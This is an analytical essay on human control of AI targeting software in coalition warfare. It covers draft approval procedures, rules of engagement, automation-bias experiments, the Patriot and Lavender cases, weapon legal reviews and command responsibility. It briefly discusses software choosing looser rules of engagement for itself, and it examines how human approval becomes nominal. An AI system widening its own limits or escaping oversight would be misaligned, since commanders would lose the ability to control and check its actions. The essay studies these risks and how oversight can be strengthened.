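The Cove also offers five draft procedures for units to try before their next exercise. It gives no timings, so the estimates here are rough and assume a practised team.

The first is spoken confirmation. The commander hears the recommendation, its score and its origins read out and acknowledges each one, which might take twenty seconds. This ensures that the commander at least knows whose software made the recommendation, but the read-out doesn't include an explanation of what the score measures. A score of 0.94 might mean only that the car is probably the right one, not that the driver is probably a fighter.

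Even a reliable score can mislead. Suppose 94 of every 100 recommendations with this score are correct, and all seven targets on the list have it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one target is wrong is 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35%. The unit's written procedure should state what the number measures and what evidence shows that it is accurate.

Data flags take less time, perhaps five seconds, if staff attach them beforehand. A flag shows that the data's origin is unknown, that a partner supplied the recommendation or that someone has recently updated the model. It changes what staff must record and whether they must review the strike later, but it doesn't stop the strike. In a coalition that relies on American software, nearly every recommendation would carry the "partner-provided" flag, and staff would soon ignore it. A flag would be more useful if it had an immediate consequence,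 such as requiring a second source whenever the model had changed since its last test.

The Cove would require a second authority to agree to a strike when expected civilian harm exceeds a threshold or the recommendation comes from a partner. This gives someone else a chance to object. Getting agreement might take thirty seconds if that person is already listening, but several minutes if staff have to find and brief them. The second officer should check a different source, because the benefit is small if both officers look at the same screen.

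The legal officer's script has five questions, which cover whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the proportionality assessment holds, where the data came from, whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The legal officer has only thirty seconds. Reading the 76 words of questions aloud at 150 words a minute takes all of that time and leaves none for answers. A full exchange would probably take a minute.

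Together, these four procedures take about 115 seconds, which is too long for a ninety-second window. The Cove suggests a signed checklist as a shorter alternative to spoken confirmation in urgent cases, but doing some of the work earlier would save more time. If the legal officer had gone through the questions when the target joined the list, and the second authority had already studied the file, each would only need to ask at 0247 what had changed. If those two checks took fifteen seconds each, the total for all four procedures would fall to 55 seconds.

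The fifth procedure, an after-action review, adds no delay before the strike but might take staff an hour or more afterwards. Staff record the model, the score, the flags and the checks, and headquarters combines the records from several units. Over time, the combined records could show whether recommendations scored at 0.94 are correct 94% of the time, provided investigators can find out who or what the strikes hit. Deveraux proposes a similar database of mishaps, modelled on the one for aviation safety.

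A team can also follow all five procedures without thinking. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, warn that commanders who repeatedly defer to software under time pressure may lose some of their own judgement, even if the software improves their decisions. Their argument comes from Aristotle's account of how habits form character, so it doesn't show how quickly this happens. Both teach at the US Army's staff college, and they recommend that officers practise planning with and without AI. The last legal question may also help preserve judgement, because nobody can answer it by reading from the screen.

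### Rewriting "humans remain in control"

Procedures set out how staff carry out a decision, but staff also need a rule that specifies who makes it. "Humans remain in control" is a common starting point, but it is almost useless as an order. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. If he is right, the statement is true of every weapon, so it doesn't forbid anything.

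A usable version has to name the decision, the person who makes it, the minimum information that person needs, the exceptions, and what happens if time or communications run out. The following draft is an illustration for the Australian cell:

> When software recommends an attack on a person, or on an object that probably has people in it, only the Australian officer named in the rules of engagement may approve it. Before approving it, the officer must have confirmation of the target from a source the software did not use, a view of the target less than two minutes old, an estimate of civilian harm at its present location, and the legal officer's advice. This rule does not apply to self-defence against an attack that troops can see happening or about to happen, or to automatic defences firing at incoming missiles, shells or uncrewed aircraft. If any of the required information is missing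 when time runs out, or staff cannot reach the officer, the attack does not go ahead. Staff keep tracking the target if they can and may submit it again. A weapon that loses its link before approval must return, or end its flight in an area the officer chose beforehand.

The first sentence covers the driver of a truck as well as a man on foot, so nobody can avoid the rule by calling the truck the target. It identifies the officer by appointment, because many people in a headquarters may hold the same rank. Deveraux warns against reserving such decisions for very senior officers, which would make a tactical weapon too slow to use. He suggests that a joint task force or division control the most controversial systems, such as those operating deep in enemy territory, and that brigades or even battalions control others.

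The confidence score isn't on the list of required information. Staff may use it to decide which recommendations to examine first, but not to confirm a target, because it comes from the software that the officer is supposed to check.

The self-defence exception refers to what troops can see, so that a forecast cannot trigger it. Software might predict that a group of men will attack a convoy in an hour. If an officer could treat this prediction as an imminent attack, he or she could avoid every other requirement.

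The default has the most serious drawback of any part of the rule, since some lawful targets will escape. It would probably have stopped the strike at 0247. The partner's sixteen hours of surveillance appear to have fed the model, so they wouldn't count as a separate source, and the commander would have needed the partner's staff to confirm the target in some other way. In the story the strike turned out well, but the commander couldn't have known that when approving it. The Cove ends by reminding officers, "You can say no." The draft makes that easier because an officer has to justify approving a strike but not letting the time run out.

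Drafters also have to choose what a weapon does when it loses contact. Deveraux reads the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as requiring a weapon to destroy itself or return to base if it needs new guidance and cannot get it. The published text requires only that the weapon stop or seek further input, which leaves the choice to drafters. A drone may injure people if it destroys itself over a town, or lead the enemy to its unit if it flies home. The draft therefore lets the officer choose an area in advance.

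Deveraux would probably find this rule too rigid for general use. He prefers a few outright prohibitions and a checklist that requires commanders to set limits for each mission, including flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. He also proposes that a lawful plan prepared by a trained and certified staff should satisfy the American requirement for appropriate human judgment. That is reasonable when the staff have planned the attack themselves, but less convincing at 0247, when strangers have done most of the planning and the Australian staff see only the result.

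### What the rules of engagement can add

The draft's first and last paragraphs could go in doctrine for every operation, while the script for reading out a recommendation belongs in a unit's standing operating procedure. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide by military lawyers from four countries, explains that rules of engagement don't give tactical instructions. Its menu of sample rules has headings for landmines, cluster munitions and computer network operations, but none for autonomy or AI.

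Tobias Vestner's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) suggests what rules of engagement could cover for AI systems. They could limit where a system may operate, list its permitted tasks and set times at which someone must check it. They could also specify whether a person controls the system directly, shares control with it or only supervises it. They could require the system to flag unexpected events, and state when an operator must inform a superior or a commander must seek legal advice. If the system learns new behaviour during an operation, they could require a new legal review.

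Limits in the rules of engagement take effect quickly because the Department of Defense already requires users of autonomous weapons to follow those rules. A new limit would apply to American crews without any change to Directive 3000.09. The rules can also set which level of command may change each limit. For example, a brigade might be allowed to shrink a drone's search area, while only the national headquarters could enlarge it.

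*From Strategy to Orders*, a working paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports a suggestion that AI might select which rules of engagement apply as conditions change. If the software could select a looser rule for itself, the rules would no longer limit it. The paper also warns that staff may struggle to oversee rules that become more detailed and change faster with AI's help.

According to Cole and colleagues, rules of engagement are lawful commands in some countries but only guidance in others. If two contingents received the same rule about AI, only one of them might have to obey it as an order.

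### Whose rules bind the officer?

A national caveat is a restriction a government places on its own forces within a coalition. Cole and colleagues assume that each country will approve the rules of engagement for its own forces and follow its own law and policy. Some governments, for instance, accept less civilian harm than the law of armed conflict would allow. An Australian officer who authorises a strike therefore remains bound by Australian rules, whoever built the software.

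The Cove agrees, but claims that in practice Australian commanders work to the standard the partner built into the tool. It offers no evidence of how often this happens, though it could easily happen without anyone noticing. The United States treats some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as lawful targets, such as oil facilities that fund it, and many of its allies disagree. Software built around American target categories might recommend an oil depot with a confidence of 0.94 and be correct by the American standard. The Australian officer would see the score but not the legal assumption behind it.

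The Cove treats Additional Protocol I and customary law as the common legal basis for the American, British and NATO standards. Australia and Britain are parties to the Protocol, but the United States has never ratified it and is bound only by the parts that are also customary law. If the legal officer has time for only one question from the script, it should therefore be the fourth, on whether Australian rules allow the strike regardless of the partner's standard.

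A joint strike has to satisfy both countries' rules. If Australia requires a second source and its partner requires a colonel's approval, a strike that an Australian officer authorises and the partner's aircraft carries out needs both, which is stricter than either country's own rule. If the officer refuses, the partner may still attack the target with its own forces under its own rules.

A refusal may not end Australia's part in the attack. *The 90-Second War* points out that joint facilities and sensors in Australia supply some of the intelligence that American models use to generate targets. A caveat that applies only to officers who authorise strikes doesn't restrict the use of that data. The government would have to set limits in its data-sharing agreements, perhaps as tags attached to the data, and rely on its partner to respect them.

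The same article warns that Australia could slow down a coalition if its staff can't work at American speed. This drawback of separate national rules is most serious when officers discover a difference between them during a strike. Cole and colleagues advise partners to negotiate such differences without settling for the lowest common denominator, and to tell the force commander about any that remain. Their handbook includes a format for a matrix of each country's rules, though secrecy often makes the rules hard to share.

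Partners could add AI to that matrix before an operation begins. Each country would state which attacks need its own officer's approval and what evidence that officer must have. The country supplying the software would explain what the confidence score measures, list the target categories the software uses and say where it has tested the model. It would also promise to announce updates. If it refused to share these details, an Australian cell could still treat the software's recommendation as a lead to investigate, but not as evidence for a strike.

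## Does a required human decision remain a real decision?

A rule can require an officer to approve every strike that software recommends, but it can't make the officer think about each one. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war against Iran, promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" while AI cut hours or days of work to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) pairs his statement with an earlier demonstration in which an American corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. With so few people examining a target, more depends on whether the officer who approves it notices a mistake.

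An approval is a real decision only if the officer would have refused given bad evidence. People can fail this test because of automation bias, by acting on wrong advice or overlooking a danger because the software raised no alarm. They can also fail it through the opposite error, algorithm aversion, by rejecting advice more reliable than their own judgement.

Aversion to automation can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

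### What the experiments found

The usual baseline is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

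People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people who knew a little more, and fell to 16% among those who knew most. These figures include sensible changes as well as mistakes, so they don't measure how often the advice misled people.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates were 8.3%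 for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 cadet trials should have included it. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. That cadet had no reason to change the answer but would count as rejecting the advice.

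Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the cadets' better results, though they don't claim to have proved it. Their regression gives little support to the explanation about AI familiarity, because participants' AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The difference could also have arisen because the cadets took the task more seriously or because the public had answered three years earlier. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way. That is sensible if the description is true, but it means that a supplier's exaggerated claim could mislead them.

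The largest experiment with military participants is an Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross showed 2,015 military personnel a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference. According to the paper's abstract, which Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

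This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they judge its recommendations well. A person who distrusts all software will reject good and bad recommendations alike.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment with a simpler tool, which labels people and objects on a screen. Cadets acted as gunners protecting a patrol and decided whether to shoot someone who appeared with a weapon or a harmless object. The labels were correct, incorrect or absent. The 54 cadets who watched clear video made the right choice 77.6% of the time, and the 27 who watched blurred video did so 69.4% of the time. The labels made no statistically significant difference in either group.

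With so few cadets, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Each clip also lasted about 20 seconds, and some cadets felt no urgency. A related article from the Australian Army Research Centre concludes that users may sometimes give the software's data no weight, contrary to what most researchers assume.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in simulated images. When a robot adviser randomly disagreed with them, participants often reversed both their identification and their decision to kill.

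Differences in participants may partly explain why studies disagree about automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. The bias was much weaker when experts did show it on realistic tasks.

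Interviews and questionnaires can't settle whether a human decision remains real, because people can't report a bias they haven't noticed. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly. But the Australian cadets stayed confident even when they were wrong, which suggests that people may misjudge their own decisions.

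The evidence suggests that military participants resist bad advice better than the public does. But it comes from short tests in which the advice was often wrong, whereas a real targeting system may be right nearly every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row may read the next one less carefully, and none of these experiments tested this.

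### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They believed a missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

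The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats and covered false alarms too little. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. A person decided to fire, but had almost no means of challenging the computer's classification.

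The second shootdown came on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, Patriot crews saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile, but there was no missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for an attack. The battery was in auto-fire mode, so the system could fire by itself once the launchers were ready. The officer did not realise that this order was the last human decision before the system fired. It shot down an American Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

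Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to automated settings. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, blamed a culture in which crews learned to trust the system without question. Requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because a human approved the launch that killed its crew. It might have saved the Hornet if the battery had also kept its launchers out of auto-fire mode.

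### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most disputed case of rapid approval is Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender, a software system, marked people as suspected militants, while another system, the Gospel, marked buildings. At its peak Lavender's list reportedly held 37,000 Palestinians. According to the investigation, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though the army knew that about 10% of the names were wrong.

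At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or less than nine days of continuous work. At an error rate of 10%, 3,700 people would be wrongly listed. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of strikes or deaths.

The Israeli military rejects this account and describes Lavender as only a database. According to The Cove, the military called the reported figures "baseless in fact" and said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". Readers can't question anonymous sources or examine the records they describe. Accounts from six officers are better evidence than an account from one, but the six may have seen only some units or weeks of the war. The military could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long officers spent on each approval and how often they refused.

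Kahn and colleagues think the early account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that the army used Lavender as it did because of the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. That would clear the reviewers of automation bias, but it wouldn't show that anyone judged each case. A commander who lowers the score needed for a strike may add thousands of people to the list in a single decision, without looking at any of them.

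Some of the harm may also have resulted from deliberate policy. The Lieber Institute's legal commentary *Algorithms of War* argues that some choices in such a system are better understood as reckless or intentional than as mistakes. Tal Mimran, a former Israeli military legal adviser cited by the NZ Herald, said the acceptable toll in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, said it was about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member in the recent war. The military says its assessments of civilian harm follow the law.

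The difference matters for reform because training reviewers to question software would reduce automation bias, but would do little if they were correctly applying a permissive order. The Israeli experiment doesn't show what happened in Gaza, because its participants weren't working through long lists under orders in wartime.

### An example with 100 recommendations

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and one officer reviews them all. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has published a measured relationship between review time and errors caught in targeting. Assume at first that the officer never rejects a correct recommendation.

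| Seconds for each recommendation | Share of errors caught | Wrong approvals left | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 9 | 33 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 5 | 33 minutes |
| 120 | 50% | 5 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 120 | 90% | 1 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 600 | 90% | 1 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Extra time helps an officer catch errors only if the officer spends it on evidence separate from the software's summary. An officer who rereads the summary for two minutes may catch no more errors than one who spends 20 seconds on it.

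A high rate of refusal doesn't prove careful review either. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and an officer refuses 20 of the 100 at random, the officer will on average block 2 of the wrong ones and 18 of the correct ones. Of the 80 strikes that go ahead, 8 will be wrong, so the error rate remains 10%. To show that its officers exercise judgement, a headquarters therefore needs to compare how often they refuse wrong recommendations with how often they refuse correct ones.

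Better software can reduce harm even if it makes the reviewer careless. If the software made only 2 errors in 100 recommendations and the officer caught just 10% of those errors, 1.8 wrong approvals would remain on average. A careful officer who caught half the errors of a worse system, one that made 10 in 100, would leave 5. But the officer using the better software would remove only one error in every 500 recommendations, so the safety would come almost entirely from the software's testing.

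The number of targets also matters. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with software that produces 50 a day. If each target takes ten minutes to review, the human process requires less than 17 hours of review a year, while the software requires more than eight hours a day. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will take over technical work and free people for larger choices, such as ensuring that attacks are lawful. That will happen only if commanders spend the time they save on checking, and they may use it to strike more targets instead.

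Even if people carefully approve each target and every strike is lawful, nobody may have decided whether the campaign as a whole should destroy so much. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the capacity to do more. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar, argue that software removes this limit on capacity. They suggest, among other things, presuming that a strike is illegal if software helped to plan it and civilian harm would exceed a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

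### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes accidents in which the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The operator appears to be in charge but has had little control over the outcome. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

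The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could easily have been blamed alone. A report that recorded only who fired would have identified the crew but left out the engineers who wrote the classification criteria, the trainers who neglected false alarms and the planners who sent the battery to war without its communications equipment. An investigation can avoid blaming the operator alone by examining all of these contributions, as the board of inquiry did.

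Even when rules require human approval, an officer who has 20 seconds for each target and sees only the software's summary has little chance to check the decision but can still be blamed for it. Senior commanders might prefer this arrangement, because it lets them increase the pace of strikes while junior staff remain responsible for mistakes.

Some complaints of this kind are unfair. An officer who had ten minutes, separate evidence and permission to refuse, but approved the target without looking, deserves much of the blame. What the officer could have known and done matters more than whose name is on the form. Filler's argument that commanders answer for systems they can't reliably understand is also useful, because it extends responsibility to the person who set the pace. How courts treat such cases is a separate question of legal liability.

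### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The most promising remedy is for people to form a view before seeing the machine's answer, but nobody appears to have tested this properly on soldiers. All the West Point cadets judged the aircraft before seeing the advice, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice first. The people in Holbrook's experiments also had an initial answer and often abandoned it.

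The best evidence comes from civilian life. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 online participants AI advice on changing the ingredients of meals. Measures that made people think before accepting the advice, including having them give their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. An army could run the same comparison in a targeting exercise by showing half the officers the recommendation only after they had recorded their own view.

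In the Israeli experiment, which tested better explanations in a military setting, more information made participants as willing to approve strikes recommended by the software as those recommended by human analysts. That is an improvement if the strikes were justified, but an explanation can also make a bad recommendation persuasive. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

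The cadets' results indirectly support training, though the study can't show which part of their education helped, if any did. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most, so a short introductory course could conceivably make officers more trusting. Armies should measure officers' errors before and after a course instead of counting how many have attended.

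Ringquist and Thompson recommend that officers practise without AI to preserve their own judgement. In 2025, Polish researchers found signs that doctors had lost skill after their hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies. When working without it, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the decline. Neither it nor any published military trial has tested whether regular practice without AI would prevent such a decline.

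Planting errors for officers to catch would measure their vigilance directly. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and records which staff spot them. A targeting cell could do the same in exercises, where a missed error can't kill anyone. If an officer caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could be from about 50% to 90%.

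In the Australian experiment, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues deliberately included wrong labels, and many cadets reported that after noticing one they distrusted later labels, even correct ones. This suggests that trainers would also need to record when trainees reject good recommendations, and to plant errors about as often as the real system makes them.

Caps on approvals per hour have not been tested in targeting. If a proper check takes two minutes, an officer can't do more than 30 an hour, and a cap at that level would at least reveal when a schedule requires more. The cap would have to apply to each officer, since a large headquarters can safely review more targets than a small one. Officers could still use the two minutes badly, and in a fast battle a cap would let some lawful targets escape. That drawback is easier to accept for planned strikes on buildings than for attacks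 on forces about to fire.

The right to refuse is also untested as a remedy for automation bias. Soldiers must already refuse clearly unlawful orders, but an officer who only doubts a recommendation is in a weaker position to refuse, particularly if superiors count strikes and ask about delays. Armies could test whether officers would use the right under pressure by giving them the same doubtful target in an exercise, with and without a superior pressing for a quick answer, and comparing how many refuse.

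## How are the limits checked and enforced?

Before a military AI system is used, a lawyer can object to it, testers can fail it, and officials can decline to field it. Once it is in use, an officer has the last chance to prevent a bad attack, by refusing a doubtful target. Investigators can only examine a bad attack afterwards, but their findings may prevent another one.

### The legal review of a new weapon

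Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. For an autonomous weapon, that last check depends on test results, because a lawyer can't tell from a design how often a drone will mistake a tractor for a tank.

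The review covers the weapon's normal, expected use and doesn't make any particular strike lawful. If a drone passes review for use against tanks in a desert, a commander who sends it into a town must still judge whether that attack is lawful.

About 174 states are parties to the Protocol, but researchers have usually counted fewer than 20 with a known review procedure. Others may review weapons informally or in secret. The United States isn't a party, but it has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before diplomats adopted the Protocol. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and no international body inspects them. In most cases a defence ministry's own lawyers review a weapon that the ministry wants to buy, so their power to block it depends on national rules.

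### Does targeting software need a review?

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare, and so whether it needs legal review. Commanders also rely on maps, radios and spreadsheets, which nobody submits for review. If every program that handles intelligence needed a review, a small legal staff would soon have a long backlog. The person who approves a strike also remains bound by the law, whatever the software recommends.

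The case for a review is stronger when software influences who appears on a target list. An officer sees one recommendation at a time and may never notice that the program regularly mistakes a certain kind of gathering for a command post. A reviewer with test data from thousands of cases could find that pattern before anyone acted on the program's recommendations. A ministry could require a review whenever a program's output can add a target or change its priority. This rule would exempt software that schedules fuel deliveries, but translation software would be harder to classify, since a mistranslated phone call can also put someone on a list.

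Retraining also raises a dispute over whether a system counts as "new". According to The Cove, Australia's AI policy commits the defence department to an Article 36 review when it acquires a system, but legal scholars including Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland are still debating whether decision-support software needs another review after an update. A retrained model may identify different objects as targets even if its name and screens stay the same.

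A military may also have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. The Cove article cites the example of Anthropic, an American AI company. The US government ended its contract with the company in February 2026, which led to litigation in two federal courts. The article urges Australia to publish what would trigger a repeat of the legal review, but doesn't propose what the trigger should be.

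A full review after every fortnightly update would be impractical. Lawyers could instead approve a range of acceptable test results for each use, and testers would check every update against that range. They would return the system to the lawyers if its results fell outside the range or if commanders wanted to use it for something new.

### What a retest has to show

An update can improve a model's average accuracy and still make it more dangerous. Suppose testers use 1,000 images, 900 from open country and 100 from towns, and the old model is right 90% of the time in both settings. The new model is right 95% of the time in open country but only 70% in towns. Testers who looked only at the average would approve the update, because overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%, even though errors in towns triple from 10 to 30.

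Rare errors also take many tests to rule out. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent tests without a mistake, so testers need roughly 300 error-free results to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%. They need that many for each setting, so a system meant for desert, forest, town and coast would need about 1,200. Even then, testers would know little about how the system would perform against an enemy who had learned to disguise vehicles from the software.

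In the United States, the director of operational test and evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to Congress and the defense secretary. The director can report that a system doesn't work but can't veto it. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

### Approval to field and to strike

Officials can keep a system out of service if it tests poorly. Senior Pentagon officials can do this for most autonomous weapons, and in Australia an Accountable Officer can decline to accept a system's risks.

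Once the system is in use, a higher headquarters can restrict it through the rules of engagement, a commander can refuse a strike, and an operator can sometimes abort one. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but the advisers normally have no veto. A commander who ignores legal advice isn't automatically guilty of a crime, but the advice may later be evidence of what the commander knew.

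### What must a commander have known?

A commander who approves an attack is directly responsible for that decision. But a commander who honestly and reasonably mistakes a school for a barracks normally hasn't committed a war crime by attacking it. An American tribunal applied this reasoning in 1948 when it acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly expected a Soviet advance, and the tribunal judged his decision by the information he had at the time.

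Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I set out command responsibility. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their command. Under Article 86, a superior who knew about a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led to that conclusion, can be responsible for it if they failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

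Because software can't commit a crime, these articles apply only to the people who use it. The Cove treats them as the legal basis for sharing accountability among the members of a targeting cell, but they apply only if someone in the cell has broken the law.

Suppose a weekly log shows that analysts opened the original images for only 5 of 200 recommended targets. The commander reads the log and does nothing, and the analysts then approve a strike on a clinic that was plainly visible in the images. The commander had clear information that the analysts were neglecting their duty to verify targets. A prosecutor would still have to prove that an analyst committed a crime, though a failure to take precautions could be enough for disciplinary action.

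If the commander never asked for the log, the outcome may depend on which law applies:

- Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that a commander must have had information available that gave warning of the crimes. The commander need not have read it, but had no general duty to go looking for it.
- The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, covers commanders who "should have known". British law uses the same standard, which could reach a commander who never arranged to receive such reports.
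- Australia's criminal code requires knowledge or recklessness, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

The first of these standards gives commanders a perverse incentive not to collect evidence about their own staff. A ministry can remove that incentive by requiring the records and requiring someone to read them.

A confidence score doesn't establish what a commander knew either. Even if a score of 0.94 reliably means a 6% chance of error, the law doesn't specify what probability of error makes an attack reckless. Article 52 of the Protocol does give some guidance for particular buildings, such as schools. Attackers who doubt whether a school is in military use must presume that it isn't.

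### Which records does enforcement need?

Investigators can't apply any of these tests without knowing what the software recommended and what people did next. The after-action record that The Cove proposes would cover part of this. A complete record would need at least:

- the exact model version and settings, so that investigators can run the same software again
- the confidence score and the minimum score that the headquarters required
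- each source and its date, including the age of any image
- who approved the strike, what legal advice they received and what evidence they opened
- when the recommendation appeared and when the officer approved or refused it

The system should create most of this record automatically, because automatic logs are harder to falsify than reports people write themselves. In 2020 an Australian inquiry led by Paul Brereton found credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. It also found that soldiers had often written their reports to make killings appear lawful. Automatic logs can still mislead. For example, a log may show that an officer had a file open for ten minutes, even if the officer didn't read it.

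People outside the chain of command have limited access to records. Military prosecutors and inspectors general can usually obtain classified records within their own country's forces. Legislative committees and government auditors can request them, but ministries may delay or contest the request. Courts can order disclosure, but governments can contest it by claiming secrecy. Journalists and victims' families generally receive redacted documents or nothing. If Australia used an American model, its investigators might need American permission to find out which version of the model had produced a recommendation.

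### The strike on the school in Minab

The most serious recent test of accountability after a strike comes from Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

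The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so its publicly known findings come mainly from unnamed officials who took part. They told Bloomberg that the military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show walls separating the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

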